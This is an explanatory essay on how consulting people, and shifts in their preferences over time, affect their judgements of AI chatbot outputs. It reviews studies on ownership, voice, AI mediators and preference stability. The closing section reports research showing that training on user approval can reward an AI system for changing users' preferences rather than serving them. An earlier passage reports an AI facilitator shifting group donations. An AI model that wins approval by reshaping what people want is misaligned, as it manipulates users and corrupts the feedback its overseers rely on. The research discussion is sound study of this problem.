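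Many of Hall and colleagues' participants defended the answers on an altered form even though they had it in front of them. The company therefore also can't rely on Ruth to catch a mistake in its copy of her answer, so it should check that copy against the original survey data before showing it to her.

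## How having a say changes the verdict

Suppose Ruth reads the reply about rents with her survey form beside her, misses nothing and answers honestly. Her verdict could still differ from a stranger's simply because she helped shape the chatbot, which would be an ownership effect.

Ruth may also like the reply more than a stranger does because it suits her better. She asked for equal room and got it. Consulting her was meant to achieve this, so liking the reply for that reason isn't a bias. To detect an ownership effect, a researcher has to keep the output and its fit with the person's tastes the same and vary only whether the person contributed.

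Psychologists have found that people tend to overvalue things they have worked on and to think a decision is fairer if they had a say in it. Either tendency could raise Ruth's approval. But being consulted can also make people angrier about a result they dislike.

### What people bid for their own work

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, had 52 American students bid for a plain IKEA storage box. Some had assembled the box themselves, and others had only inspected an assembled one. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Students therefore had a reason to bid what the box was worth to them, because their bid decided whether they bought it but not what they paid. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were identical, so the builders couldn't have adapted theirs to their own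 taste.

A second experiment is closer to the choice between Ruth and a peer. Beginners folded a paper frog or crane and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Outsiders, who didn't know who had made these frogs and cranes, bid 5 cents for them. Outsiders bid 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the work of experienced folders.

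The beginners may have known that their frogs were poor and wanted them anyway. To check, the researchers had another 14 students fold cranes and guess what the average student would bid for them. The guesses averaged 21 cents and the students' own bids 19 cents. If such a small group is any guide, asking Ruth whether other people would accept the reply wouldn't remove an ownership effect, because she would expect them to see the same merits in it.

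The work also had to end in a finished product. Students who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Students who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for their own and 29 cents for their partner's, a gap that could be due to chance. In the last experiment, with 39 people, those who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early bid 59 cents, although they had all the pieces.

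### Designing without building

Ruth wrote a sentence and engineers did the rest, which is more like ordering a product to one's own design than building it. Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization*, studied websites where customers do this. In one experiment, business students saw a college T-shirt on a poster and bid €4.75 for it on average. Other students spent about 23 minutes reproducing the same design with an online tool and bid €6.85 on average for their T-shirt. They had only copied the design, so their T-shirt suited them no better than the one on the poster.

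But 23 minutes with a design might make anyone fonder of it, or put people in a good mood. So the researchers had some students do the same copying and then bid on the T-shirt from the poster. These students bid €5.26, not significantly more than students who had copied nothing, but significantly less than students who bid on their own copy. Doing the work therefore didn't raise bids much unless people were bidding on what they had made.

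The size of the effect depended on how good the design was. In another experiment, the researchers used two designs, one of which students found more attractive.

| Design | Average bid by students who had only seen it | Average bid by students who had reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| More attractive | €5.35 | €10.25 |
| Less attractive | €5.24 | €7.18 |

Students who had only seen the T-shirts bid almost the same for both, while those who had made them bid about €3 more for the attractive one. If opinions about chatbots work the same way, the ownership effect will be larger for replies that people already like, so the company can't measure it once and subtract the same amount from every rating.

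Pride seems to matter more than effort. In a study with 116 students, some designed the graphics for a pair of skis and others chose from 28 professional designs. The designers bid €74 on average and the choosers €46. The designers' sense of accomplishment and the better fit of designs made to their own taste together accounted statistically for the gap. How tiring they found the process made no difference.

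People also feel more like a product's creator when they have more control over it. Students bid €30 for a watch when they could draw on the face and upload pictures, but €19 when they could only pick from set options, though better fit may again explain some of the difference. Franke and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a customer who merely states preferences and leaves the design to software may not feel like its creator. Ruth is in that position. OpenAI's participants, who ranked answers that a model had written, may feel even less ownership than she does. Someone who wrote a rule on Polis and later found it in the published list might feel more ownership than Ruth.

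### Where the effect disappears

Later researchers have found the effect with other products. In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) confirmed that people will pay more for things they assemble, and concluded that they do so because they feel the things are theirs.

In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) had every participant build one of two financial portfolios to a set specification and then value both. People felt more attached to the portfolio they had built, but valued it only 0.14% more than the other. The study was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about half a per cent. Participants found the task demanding and felt proud of finishing it, so a lack of effort or pride can't explain the small difference.

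A portfolio's value depends on the money it will pay out, whoever built it, while a T-shirt's value depends on how much its owner likes it. If that explains the difference, ownership should affect Ruth's answer to "Do you like this reply?" more than her answer to "Does this reply give each side the same space?", which she can check by counting lines. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI outputs.

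There are other reasons to expect a modest effect in Ruth's case. In the experiments with boxes and T-shirts, people bid soon after finishing the work, whereas six months have passed since the survey. Norton and colleagues also suggest that people may feel less ownership of a project when many others contribute to it, and Ruth was one of 500. The evidence on sharing is mixed, though. Five- and six-year-olds in Britain and India preferred a toy they had assembled to an identical copy, even if they had built it with a partner. But they shared the work with only one other child, which is very different from sharing it with 499 other adults.

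### Being asked makes a decision seem fairer

Psychologists who study fairness call the chance to give a decision-maker one's opinion "voice". Voice may make a decision seem fairer because it gives people some influence over the result, and also because being listened to is a sign of respect, even when it doesn't affect the result.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) separated these explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students in their experiment received a performance goal for a task. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some never gave it. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did, which influence over the goal can't explain.

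If the same is true of surveys, the company could raise Ruth's opinion of its fairness by asking what she wants and then ignoring her answer. The finding also suggests that comparing people like Ruth with their peers could understate how much voice matters. Asking peers for a verdict gives them a chance to speak too, although a late one, so their fairness ratings may already include some of the benefit of being asked.

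Voice can also backfire. The psychologist Robert Folger, whose experiments in the 1970s helped establish the voice effect, found that people who had been allowed to speak and still got a poor result could be more dissatisfied than people who had never been asked. This was especially likely when they learned that others also thought the result was unfair. Being consulted leads people to expect that their opinion will count, and a result that ignores it can make the consultation look like a sham.

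People can also feel included without gaining more of a say. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people each took part in three five-minute discussions, one without a facilitator and two with an AI facilitator. One version of the AI summarised what people had said, and the other asked questions when, for example, the group agreed too quickly.

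Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, although it didn't significantly increase agreement. In explaining why, 90 people who preferred the summaries and 106 who preferred the questions mentioned inclusivity, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard". Yet the facilitators did not make participation more equal. Messages were spread about as unevenly among the three people with an AI as without one, and the group sent about 14 messages per discussion with an AI and 15 without. The AI also influenced the decisions. Participants gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none.

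Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be too strong. Someone who sends only two messages can be heard better if a facilitator repeats their point to the others, and a count of messages wouldn't show that. Still, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI shifted where the money went. If the company asks Ruth whether it listened to her, a yes may reflect how it treated her more than what the chatbot does.

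### An AI mediator that revises its drafts

The experiments on ownership mostly used objects, and those on voice mostly measured judgements of fairness. The most direct evidence about outputs that researchers or AI models make from people's opinions comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 British adults.

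Participants worked in small groups, usually of five. Each privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turned the paragraphs into 16 possible statements for the group. A reward model then predicted how each person would rank these statements, and the system counted the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. It repeated this process to produce several statements for the group to rate and rank.

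The participants then wrote critiques of the statement the group had ranked highest. The system used the critiques and the original opinions to write revised statements, which the group also ranked. Finally, everyone chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. This experiment did not include critiques. Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

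An ownership effect can't easily explain this preference, because both mediators worked from the same people's opinions. Pride in having contributed should raise the ratings of both statements about equally. The company could likewise ask Ruth to compare replies from two models that had both learned from her answer.

### What the outside raters saw

The researchers also asked 155 people outside the groups to rate the statements, with five raters for each. These raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. They also thought the AI's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

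The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. According to the article's one-page summary, outside judges gave the AI higher ratings for "perceived fairness". That may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, because the AI had no clear advantage on the question about fair summaries.

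Fair summary and inclusion of the minority are the features closest to fidelity. The participants may therefore have preferred the AI's statements because they were better written rather than more faithful, or they may have noticed distortions of their own opinions that outsiders missed. The results don't show which, because the two groups answered different questions. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and how good its argument was, while the outside raters assessed particular features of it. To find out whether contributing changed anyone's verdict, the researchers would have had to ask both groups the same questions.

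### Separating better statements from effort

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The critiques may have improved the statements. But participants had also worked longer by the time they saw the revisions, and people often value something more after working for it, an effect psychologists call "effort justification". In the classic experiment, published in 1959, a harsher initiation into a discussion group made women like the group more.

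Tessler and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment with 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had received their critiques and one that had not. Participants again preferred the statements that used the critiques, and the preference remained significant when the researchers controlled for the statements' length.

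An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose that 60% of a group would approve of the initial statement. Writing a critique raises approval of whatever people read next by 5 points, and using the critiques to improve the statement adds another 7. The revised statement then gets 72%, 12 points more than the initial one. In the control experiment, people judge both statements after writing critiques, so the two get 65% and 72%. The 7-point difference comes from using the critiques, since the effort of writing them raised both scores equally.

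The design also rules out the possibility that people prefer whatever they see later in the session. In a separate analysis, the researchers measured how far the statements moved towards the critics by placing each text on a line between "yes" and "no" and calculating how much weight it gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them 0.36, which shows that the text itself had changed, as well as people's feelings about it.

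But equal effort doesn't guarantee an equal sense of ownership. The students who copied a T-shirt and bid on their own copy bid €1.59 more than those who did the same work but bid on the one from the poster. In the control experiment, only one of the two versions contained anything from the participants' critiques. Some people may have preferred that version because they recognised their own point, even if the point didn't improve the statement.

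The remaining 7 points in the example could therefore come from three sources. The critiques may have made the statement better for everyone, perhaps by removing a mistake. They may have made it suit these particular critics better. Or the critics may have enjoyed seeing their influence. Outside raters could have helped identify the first source, but they compared only the AI's statements with the human mediators'. In a fuller design, both the critics and the outside raters would rate the original and revised statements.

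The control also doesn't measure any ownership people may have felt from the start. Both versions of the system used their original opinions, so if having written an opinion raised approval by 10 points, it did so for both statements and cancelled out. The comparison can still show whether critiques help, but a company that wants to know how far it can trust Ruth's approval needs to know how large that increase is.

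The participants' opinions also changed during the process. At the end of two thirds of the rounds, participants said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. An outsider who compared the statement with those first opinions could find it less faithful than the participants did, and both could be right because the participants were comparing it with their current views.

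### Trust in the process and in the algorithm

People may also endorse a statement because they think the process behind it was fair, even if it doesn't fully match their view. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have done this. That would be a voice effect, and such an endorsement isn't good evidence that the statement represents the person.

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding how it works. Its designers had to choose how to combine rankings and train the models, and different choices could produce different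 statements. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research on how such perceptions of the machine affect the outcome.

The researchers had told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so the concern is reasonable. But both versions in the control experiment were AI systems, so an impression of objectivity should have helped both. In the comparison with human mediators, it could have favoured the AI if participants could tell which statement was whose. People don't always assume an AI will do better, though. In a representative survey, Germans expected discussions to be worse with an AI facilitator than with a human one.

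The Habermas Machine's developers have since taken up part of the problem. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask how participants can know that a statement comes from their opinions when language models are opaque and unpredictable. They propose building explicit fairness rules into the system, for instance in how it counts the predicted votes, and monitoring whether it follows them. These checks would give people better reasons for their trust, but wouldn't show how much their approval depends on that trust. To measure this, the company could show everyone the same reply, tell a random half that an AI model wrote it and the other half that a person did, then explain the deception afterwards.

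### When a say makes people kinder or harsher

No experiment has directly compared ratings of the same AI output by people who supplied opinions and people who didn't, when the output fits both groups' preferences equally well. The predictions below rest on research about boxes, T-shirts, performance goals and group statements.

Preference-givers are probably more lenient than their peers when they felt they were creating something, can see their contribution in a finished product and think the product is good. They are also likely to be more lenient when asked about liking or fairness. Someone who wrote a rule, saw it adopted and rated the chatbot the same afternoon would probably be more lenient. Ruth is probably less affected, because she wrote one sentence half a year ago.

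People will probably judge an output that ignores their preferences more harshly if the company asked for those preferences and led them to think they would count. Members of France's citizens' assembly on climate, for example, gave their government poor marks for what it did with their proposals. People who lost a vote may react less strongly if they accept that the vote was fair, so the company should explain how it chose between conflicting answers before it asks for verdicts.

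Both reactions can occur in the same survey and cancel out. Suppose the company adopted the view held by two thirds of the 500, and being consulted raises approval by 6 points among these winners but lowers it by 12 among the losers. The average change is (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 12), or zero. The company would see no difference between the 500 and a fresh sample with the same mix of opinions, and might conclude that having a say had no effect. To see the effect, it would have to compare the winners with unconsulted people who also want equal room, and the losers with unconsulted people who also want a straight answer.

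## When preferences shift between asking and judging

Comparing winners with losers works only if people still want what they wanted when they were surveyed. Now that her rent has gone up, Ruth may reject the balanced replies she asked for. The company would then record a failure even though the chatbot had followed her request.

People can change their answer without changing their mind, though. Ruth may have been so unsure from the start that she would have answered differently if the company had asked her a day later. The company may also have caused the change, because its survey made her think about political neutrality or because six months of using the chatbot changed what she expects from it.

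What the company should do depends on why Ruth's answers changed. It can measure random inconsistency and allow for it. If Ruth's life has changed what she wants, the company should perhaps ask her again. But if the chatbot changed her standards, her approval may be poor evidence that it is any good.

### How often people repeat their own answers

Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it for chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

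Participants preferred the same reply the second time in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% for replies they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". Because there were so few participants, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" apparently counted as a change, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have reversed.

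More evidence comes from moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In one case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work.

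In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time for the three easy ones, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three contested ones, which included the example above.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 68%, because they measure how often people make their usual choice rather than how often two of their answers match. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Someone who made 20 choices by tossing a coin would, on average, appear to make a "usual choice" 59% of the time.

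Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency. On all three contested choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. If people judge political replies in the same way, Ruth's verdict will be least reliable when the company is choosing between two similar versions of the chatbot.

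### Patients who change their minds

Doctors have a practical reason to care whether preferences last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that recording patients' wishes in advance assumes those wishes will stay the same even if the patients' health changes.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews found preferences to be stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed their goals or preferences rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions.

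Some of that rise would occur even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference between two treatments but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The chance that their answer changes at least once is 32% if researchers ask twice, 59% if they ask four times and 79% if they ask seven times, the most that any of the studies asked. A measure that counts "any change" therefore makes people look more fickle the more often researchers ask.

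Noise can't easily explain changes that follow events in a patient's life. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to move from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one. If real changes accumulated over time, studies with longer follow-up should record more change, but Murali and colleagues found no sign of this pattern. Their comparison covered only 15 studies of very different patients, so it could easily have missed one.

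It is unclear how far this applies to healthy people. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research on older people concerned specific treatments, and that most participants were white, lived in the community and came from North America or Europe. Opinions about chatbots may be less stable than these preferences because people have had less reason to think about chatbots.

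### The highest approval an output can get

If people don't always agree with themselves, no output can win everyone's approval. Suppose everyone has a settled preference between two kinds of reply, but each answer they give has a 20% chance of being wrong. Two answers from the same person match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%), so they match 68% of the time, the same as in the chatbot study.

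The company then shows each person a reply that matches what they truly prefer. People judge it correctly 80% of the time, so its approval rate is 80%. Another reply matches what each person said in the survey, including the mistakes. People approve of it only when their second answer matches their first, so its approval rate is 68%.

A stand-in who checked the copied replies against the survey forms would pass all of them, while the people who filled in the forms would reject 32%. The whole gap would come from people's inconsistency, but someone who saw only these two results might conclude that the stand-ins were too lenient or that the chatbot had misunderstood people.

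The company can estimate the ceiling from test-retest agreement. If a person's two answers to the same question agree a share A of the time, the chance that any one answer is right is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, and this is the ceiling. Agreement of 68% gives a ceiling of 80%, and agreement of 74% gives 85%.

The formula assumes that everyone makes mistakes equally often and that mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated. If instead half the people were always consistent and the other half had no preference and answered at random, agreement would be 75%, and the formula would give a ceiling of 85%. The real ceiling would be 75%, because even the best reply would be approved only half the time by people who answer at random. Agreement can also be misleadingly high if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the order of the patients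 and their features.

Group results can stay steady even when many individuals change their answers. If two thirds of the 500 want equal room and 20% of answers are wrong, about 60% will ask for it. In a second survey, about a third of people will answer differently, but the changes will mostly cancel out, so the new total will usually be within five points of the old one. A company that saw 60% both times might think it had measured opinion accurately, although the true figure is 67%. Random errors pull every result towards an even split, and repeating the survey reveals this only if the company compares each person's two answers.

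### Scoring a stand-in against self-agreement

One way to allow for people's inconsistency is to compare how well a stand-in predicts their answers with how well they reproduce those answers themselves. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for AI models that imitated 1,052 Americans. Each participant gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, answered a long list of survey questions, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview.

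The model correctly predicted 68.85% of participants' answers in the General Social Survey, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85. A later version of the paper uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives it each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. In a test with 200 of the participants, this model matched their answers 73% of the time, while the participants matched their own answers 80% of the time two weeks later, a ratio of about 0.91.

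The ratio makes results easier to interpret because low accuracy can partly reflect people's inconsistency in their own choices. For example, relatives predicted 68% of patients' treatment choices correctly. If patients would have repeated only 80% of those choices themselves, relatives would score 0.85, the same as Park and colleagues' first model.

However, scores can exceed 1. In the example with 20% errors, a stand-in who knew everyone's true preference would match 80% of their answers, while people match 68% of their own, so the stand-in would score 1.18. The ratio also makes guessing look better than it is, since someone who tossed a coin would match half the answers but score 0.74.

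Both problems matter when interpreting the chatbot study with the ten returning participants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a reward model that predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an ordinary AI judge. The reward model can probably still improve. By the formula above, a model that always predicted people's true preferences would match about 85% of the strong preferences they stated, though ten people are too few to fix that ceiling precisely. The reward model's score of 0.99 suggests almost no room for improvement because it divides 72.8% by 73.9%, the share of their own strong preferences that people repeated.

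A better score corrects for guessing, as kappa does. For a choice between two equally popular options, the correction doubles the agreement rate and subtracts 1. Self-agreement of 68% becomes 0.36, and the 80% ceiling becomes 0.60, which is the square root of 0.36. The adjustment should therefore divide a stand-in's score by the square root of self-agreement, with both on this scale. The later version of Park and colleagues' paper uses this kind of correction for personality scores.

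No such correction can separate noise from real change. If Ruth wanted equal room when she took the survey but really wants a straight answer now, her change of mind lowers the measured self-agreement. The company would then excuse a stand-in's mistakes about her because she seemed unpredictable, when it should have given the stand-in more recent information.

### Separating noise from real change

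Repeating a question after different intervals helps to separate random errors from real changes in preference. Random errors should be about as common after three days as after six months, whereas real changes build up. Suppose the company asks people the same question twice within a week and their answers match 68% of the time. After six months, the figure has fallen to 59%. It would still be 68% if nobody had really changed, and 32% if everyone had switched sides. A fall of 9 points out of a possible 36 means that a quarter of people really changed, although 41% gave a different answer.

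Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for this pattern in choices about who should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models tended to agree. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but two weeks is a short time for moral views to change.

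The researchers also divided people by how consistently they answered repeated questions and how much their models changed. The 147 people who were steady on both measures relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. Another 153 people were unsteady on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

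AI models trained on one person's choices made mistakes about 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group than for the steady one, and mistakes for the unsteady group tended to become more common with time after training. If Ruth is in the unsteady group, a company that builds a stand-in from her survey answers should expect the same, and should test it on her recent choices rather than old ones.

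Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why somebody's preferences changed, and recommend asking for reasons. If Ruth explains that her rent went up, the company can be fairly confident that the change is real, though people do give fluent reasons for choices they didn't make. If she can't remember wanting anything else, she may have changed gradually or may never have had a firm view.

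### When the survey changes the person

Taking part in a survey can change a person's later answers, an effect called panel conditioning. The first survey may prompt people to read about the subject or discuss it with friends. They may also learn how surveys work, for instance that a "yes" leads to five more questions. Ruth had probably never thought about chatbots and political balance before the company asked. Since then, she may have started to notice replies that favour one side.

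A fresh random sample can help separate a change in public opinion from the effect of having taken the first survey. Suppose 60% of the 500 wanted equal room in the first survey and 70% want it now. The company asks the same question of people it has never surveyed, and 66% of them want equal room. Support in the country has therefore risen by about 6 points, and the remaining 4 points may come from having taken the first survey.

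The 4 points could also come from drop-out. If people who wanted a straight answer were less likely to reply the second time, the share wanting equal room would rise without anyone changing their mind. The company can check this by looking up the first answers of the people who came back. If 64% of them had wanted equal room in the first survey, drop-out alone would explain the gap.

The medical studies offer indirect evidence on conditioning. In some, patients discussed plans for their care between two rounds of questions, which should affect people more than a questionnaire does. Murali and colleagues estimate that the share of patients who changed their preferences was 20 percentage points higher in these studies, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 41 points. Three randomised trials found no significant effect of these conversations. In the kidney experiments, the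 steady group's growing reliance on a few features might be a form of conditioning, because practice with dozens of similar choices could have taught people a simpler way to choose. This can't be confirmed because neither study had a comparison group that answered for the first time at the end.

### When grading changes the standard

People may also revise their standards while they are judging. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine people with coding experience used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract names of people, companies and other things from tweets. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and then saw how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

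Some participants added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first rejected any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether a model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

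Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were. More time might not solve this, because the criteria depended partly on what the model produced, and a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares the participants to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common errors. The study had only nine participants, with one short session each, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is or whether it eventually stops.

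Ruth wrote her rule before seeing any of the replies it would produce. After reading 20 of them, she might decide that equal room makes sense for rent caps but not for a claim that an election was stolen. She would be learning where her preference applies more than abandoning it. How closely the replies follow her original words would then be a poor measure of success, and a stand-in who has only the survey form would miss the problem.

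Drift also affects peers, who form their standards while reading the same replies. To limit drift, the company could show all its judges a varied set of replies before asking for verdicts that count, and let them change earlier verdicts. One participant in the EvalGen study suggested looking at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Another twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. If Ruth does the same, her verdicts will look reliable but won't show what she now thinks.

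If people must judge in a single pass, the company should at least randomise the order of the replies for each person. Otherwise, people will judge a version of the chatbot that always comes last by different standards from one that always comes first.

### Budgets that moved during a study

Measuring satisfaction is harder when the process that produces the output also changes what people want. Anthis and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their AI agents on real people. Each of the 746 participants took part in three processes in random order, and each produced a four-part budget for a different AI policy topic, such as privacy or education.

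In direct discussion, the participant talked with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In representation, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar discussion. In the simplest process, a single AI model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews, and then wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was lowest with the single model, at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation and 7.6 for direct discussion.

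Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between being represented and speaking for themselves. People seem to value taking part for reasons other than accuracy, so satisfaction with a process can't be used to measure its fidelity.

Participants also stated their own ideal budget before and after each process. It changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation. The second change is large, given that participants had only answered a few questions and an agent had spoken for them.

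Some of the movement must be noise, because few people can say to the nearest point how they would divide a budget. Random errors don't cancel out in this measure, since it ignores direction. Suppose someone's settled preference is 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but they say 45, 25, 20 and 10 before the process and 35, 35, 20 and 10 after it. Their budget appears to have moved by 10 points, although their preference hasn't changed.

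A movement of 13.9 points requires an average change of only about 7 points in each of the four priorities. If each figure varied randomly around a fixed preference with a standard deviation of about 6 points, noise alone would produce the whole movement. That much variation is plausible for people who answer in round numbers. No group simply waited and stated its budget again, so we can't tell from the study how much noise there was.

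The 1.5-point gap between the two processes is more trustworthy. Participants did both in random order, and noise should have affected both about equally, so direct discussion probably changed people's views more. The real difference may be larger than 1.5 points. If noise is independent of real change, their squares roughly add up to the square of the measured shift. So if the 13.9-point shift after representation were all noise, direct discussion would need a real shift of about 6.6 points to reach 15.4 (√(15.4² − 13.9²)).

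It would also help to check the direction of the changes, because noise should move people's budgets away from the group's final budget as often as towards it. If most participants moved towards it, the process was persuading them, or they were coming to accept the result. In either case, their later budgets would make the group's decision look more faithful than their earlier ones would.

### Whether the earlier or later preference should count

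Suppose the company has ruled out noise, so Ruth did want equal room before and does want a straight answer now. The company has to decide which preference to honour. Keswani and colleagues ask the same question about kidney choices and argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed. An AI model should follow people's earlier, more careful choices if they later simplified them because they were tired, but follow the later choices if they had worked out what they cared about.

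The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler offer a standard that seems to favour the later preference. In their work on "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them, they say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Ruth has to use the chatbot now, so her present judgement seems to be the relevant one. But Sunstein acknowledged in a 2018 article that the standard may give no single answer when the nudge shapes people's preferences. For example, employees might be content with whichever of two pension plans their employer chose, and then their contentment can't show which plan was better.

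The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether people can judge in advance. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses events such as becoming a parent, which people can't fully imagine beforehand and which may change what they care about. They therefore can't simply rely on their present preferences when deciding, and they don't yet know their future ones. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

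A rent increase is not transformative in this sense, because Ruth could have imagined one when she filled in the survey. Relying on a chatbot for all one's political information for ten years might be transformative. If so, a company that surveyed people before chatbots existed could not have learned what they would want from one, however carefully they answered.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats a person's past, present and future selves like different people whose views need to be combined. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person make decisions using a weighted average of what those selves value. Suppose that at the time of the survey Ruth would have scored the balanced reply 9 out of 10 and a reply favouring a rent cap 3, but she now scores them 4 and 8. If both selves count equally, the balanced reply wins by 6.5 to 5.5. It wins as long as her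 earlier self gets more than 40% of the weight.

The calculation makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to choose the weights. It also assumes that a 9 from Ruth six months ago means the same as a 9 from her today. And few people think they should become astronauts because they wanted to at seven, so it isn't obvious why a preference that nobody holds any more should count at all.

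Ruth's earlier preference should count for more than a childhood ambition, because she was helping to set a rule for everyone. She may have asked for balance because she knew that people with a stake in an issue want the chatbot to take their side. If the company let her rewrite the rule as soon as she had such a stake, it would have to do the same for her landlord. Until the company holds a new survey, whoever judges whether it kept its word should use the old answers. But a personal assistant that only Ruth uses should normally follow what she wants now, because nobody else relies on her earlier answer.

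### Winning approval by changing the judge

A system can raise its approval by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want to match what it gives them. It can do the second without deceiving them. In the EvalGen study, the two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing the model's outputs. More of those outputs would then pass, even though they hadn't improved.

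Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward an AI system for influencing its users. Suppose a chatbot scores higher when users approve, and users who have grown used to short, confident answers approve more often. Training will then favour behaviour that gets users used to such answers. The researchers compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed some unwanted influence or made the system too cautious, for example by discouraging it from teaching people anything that might change their minds.

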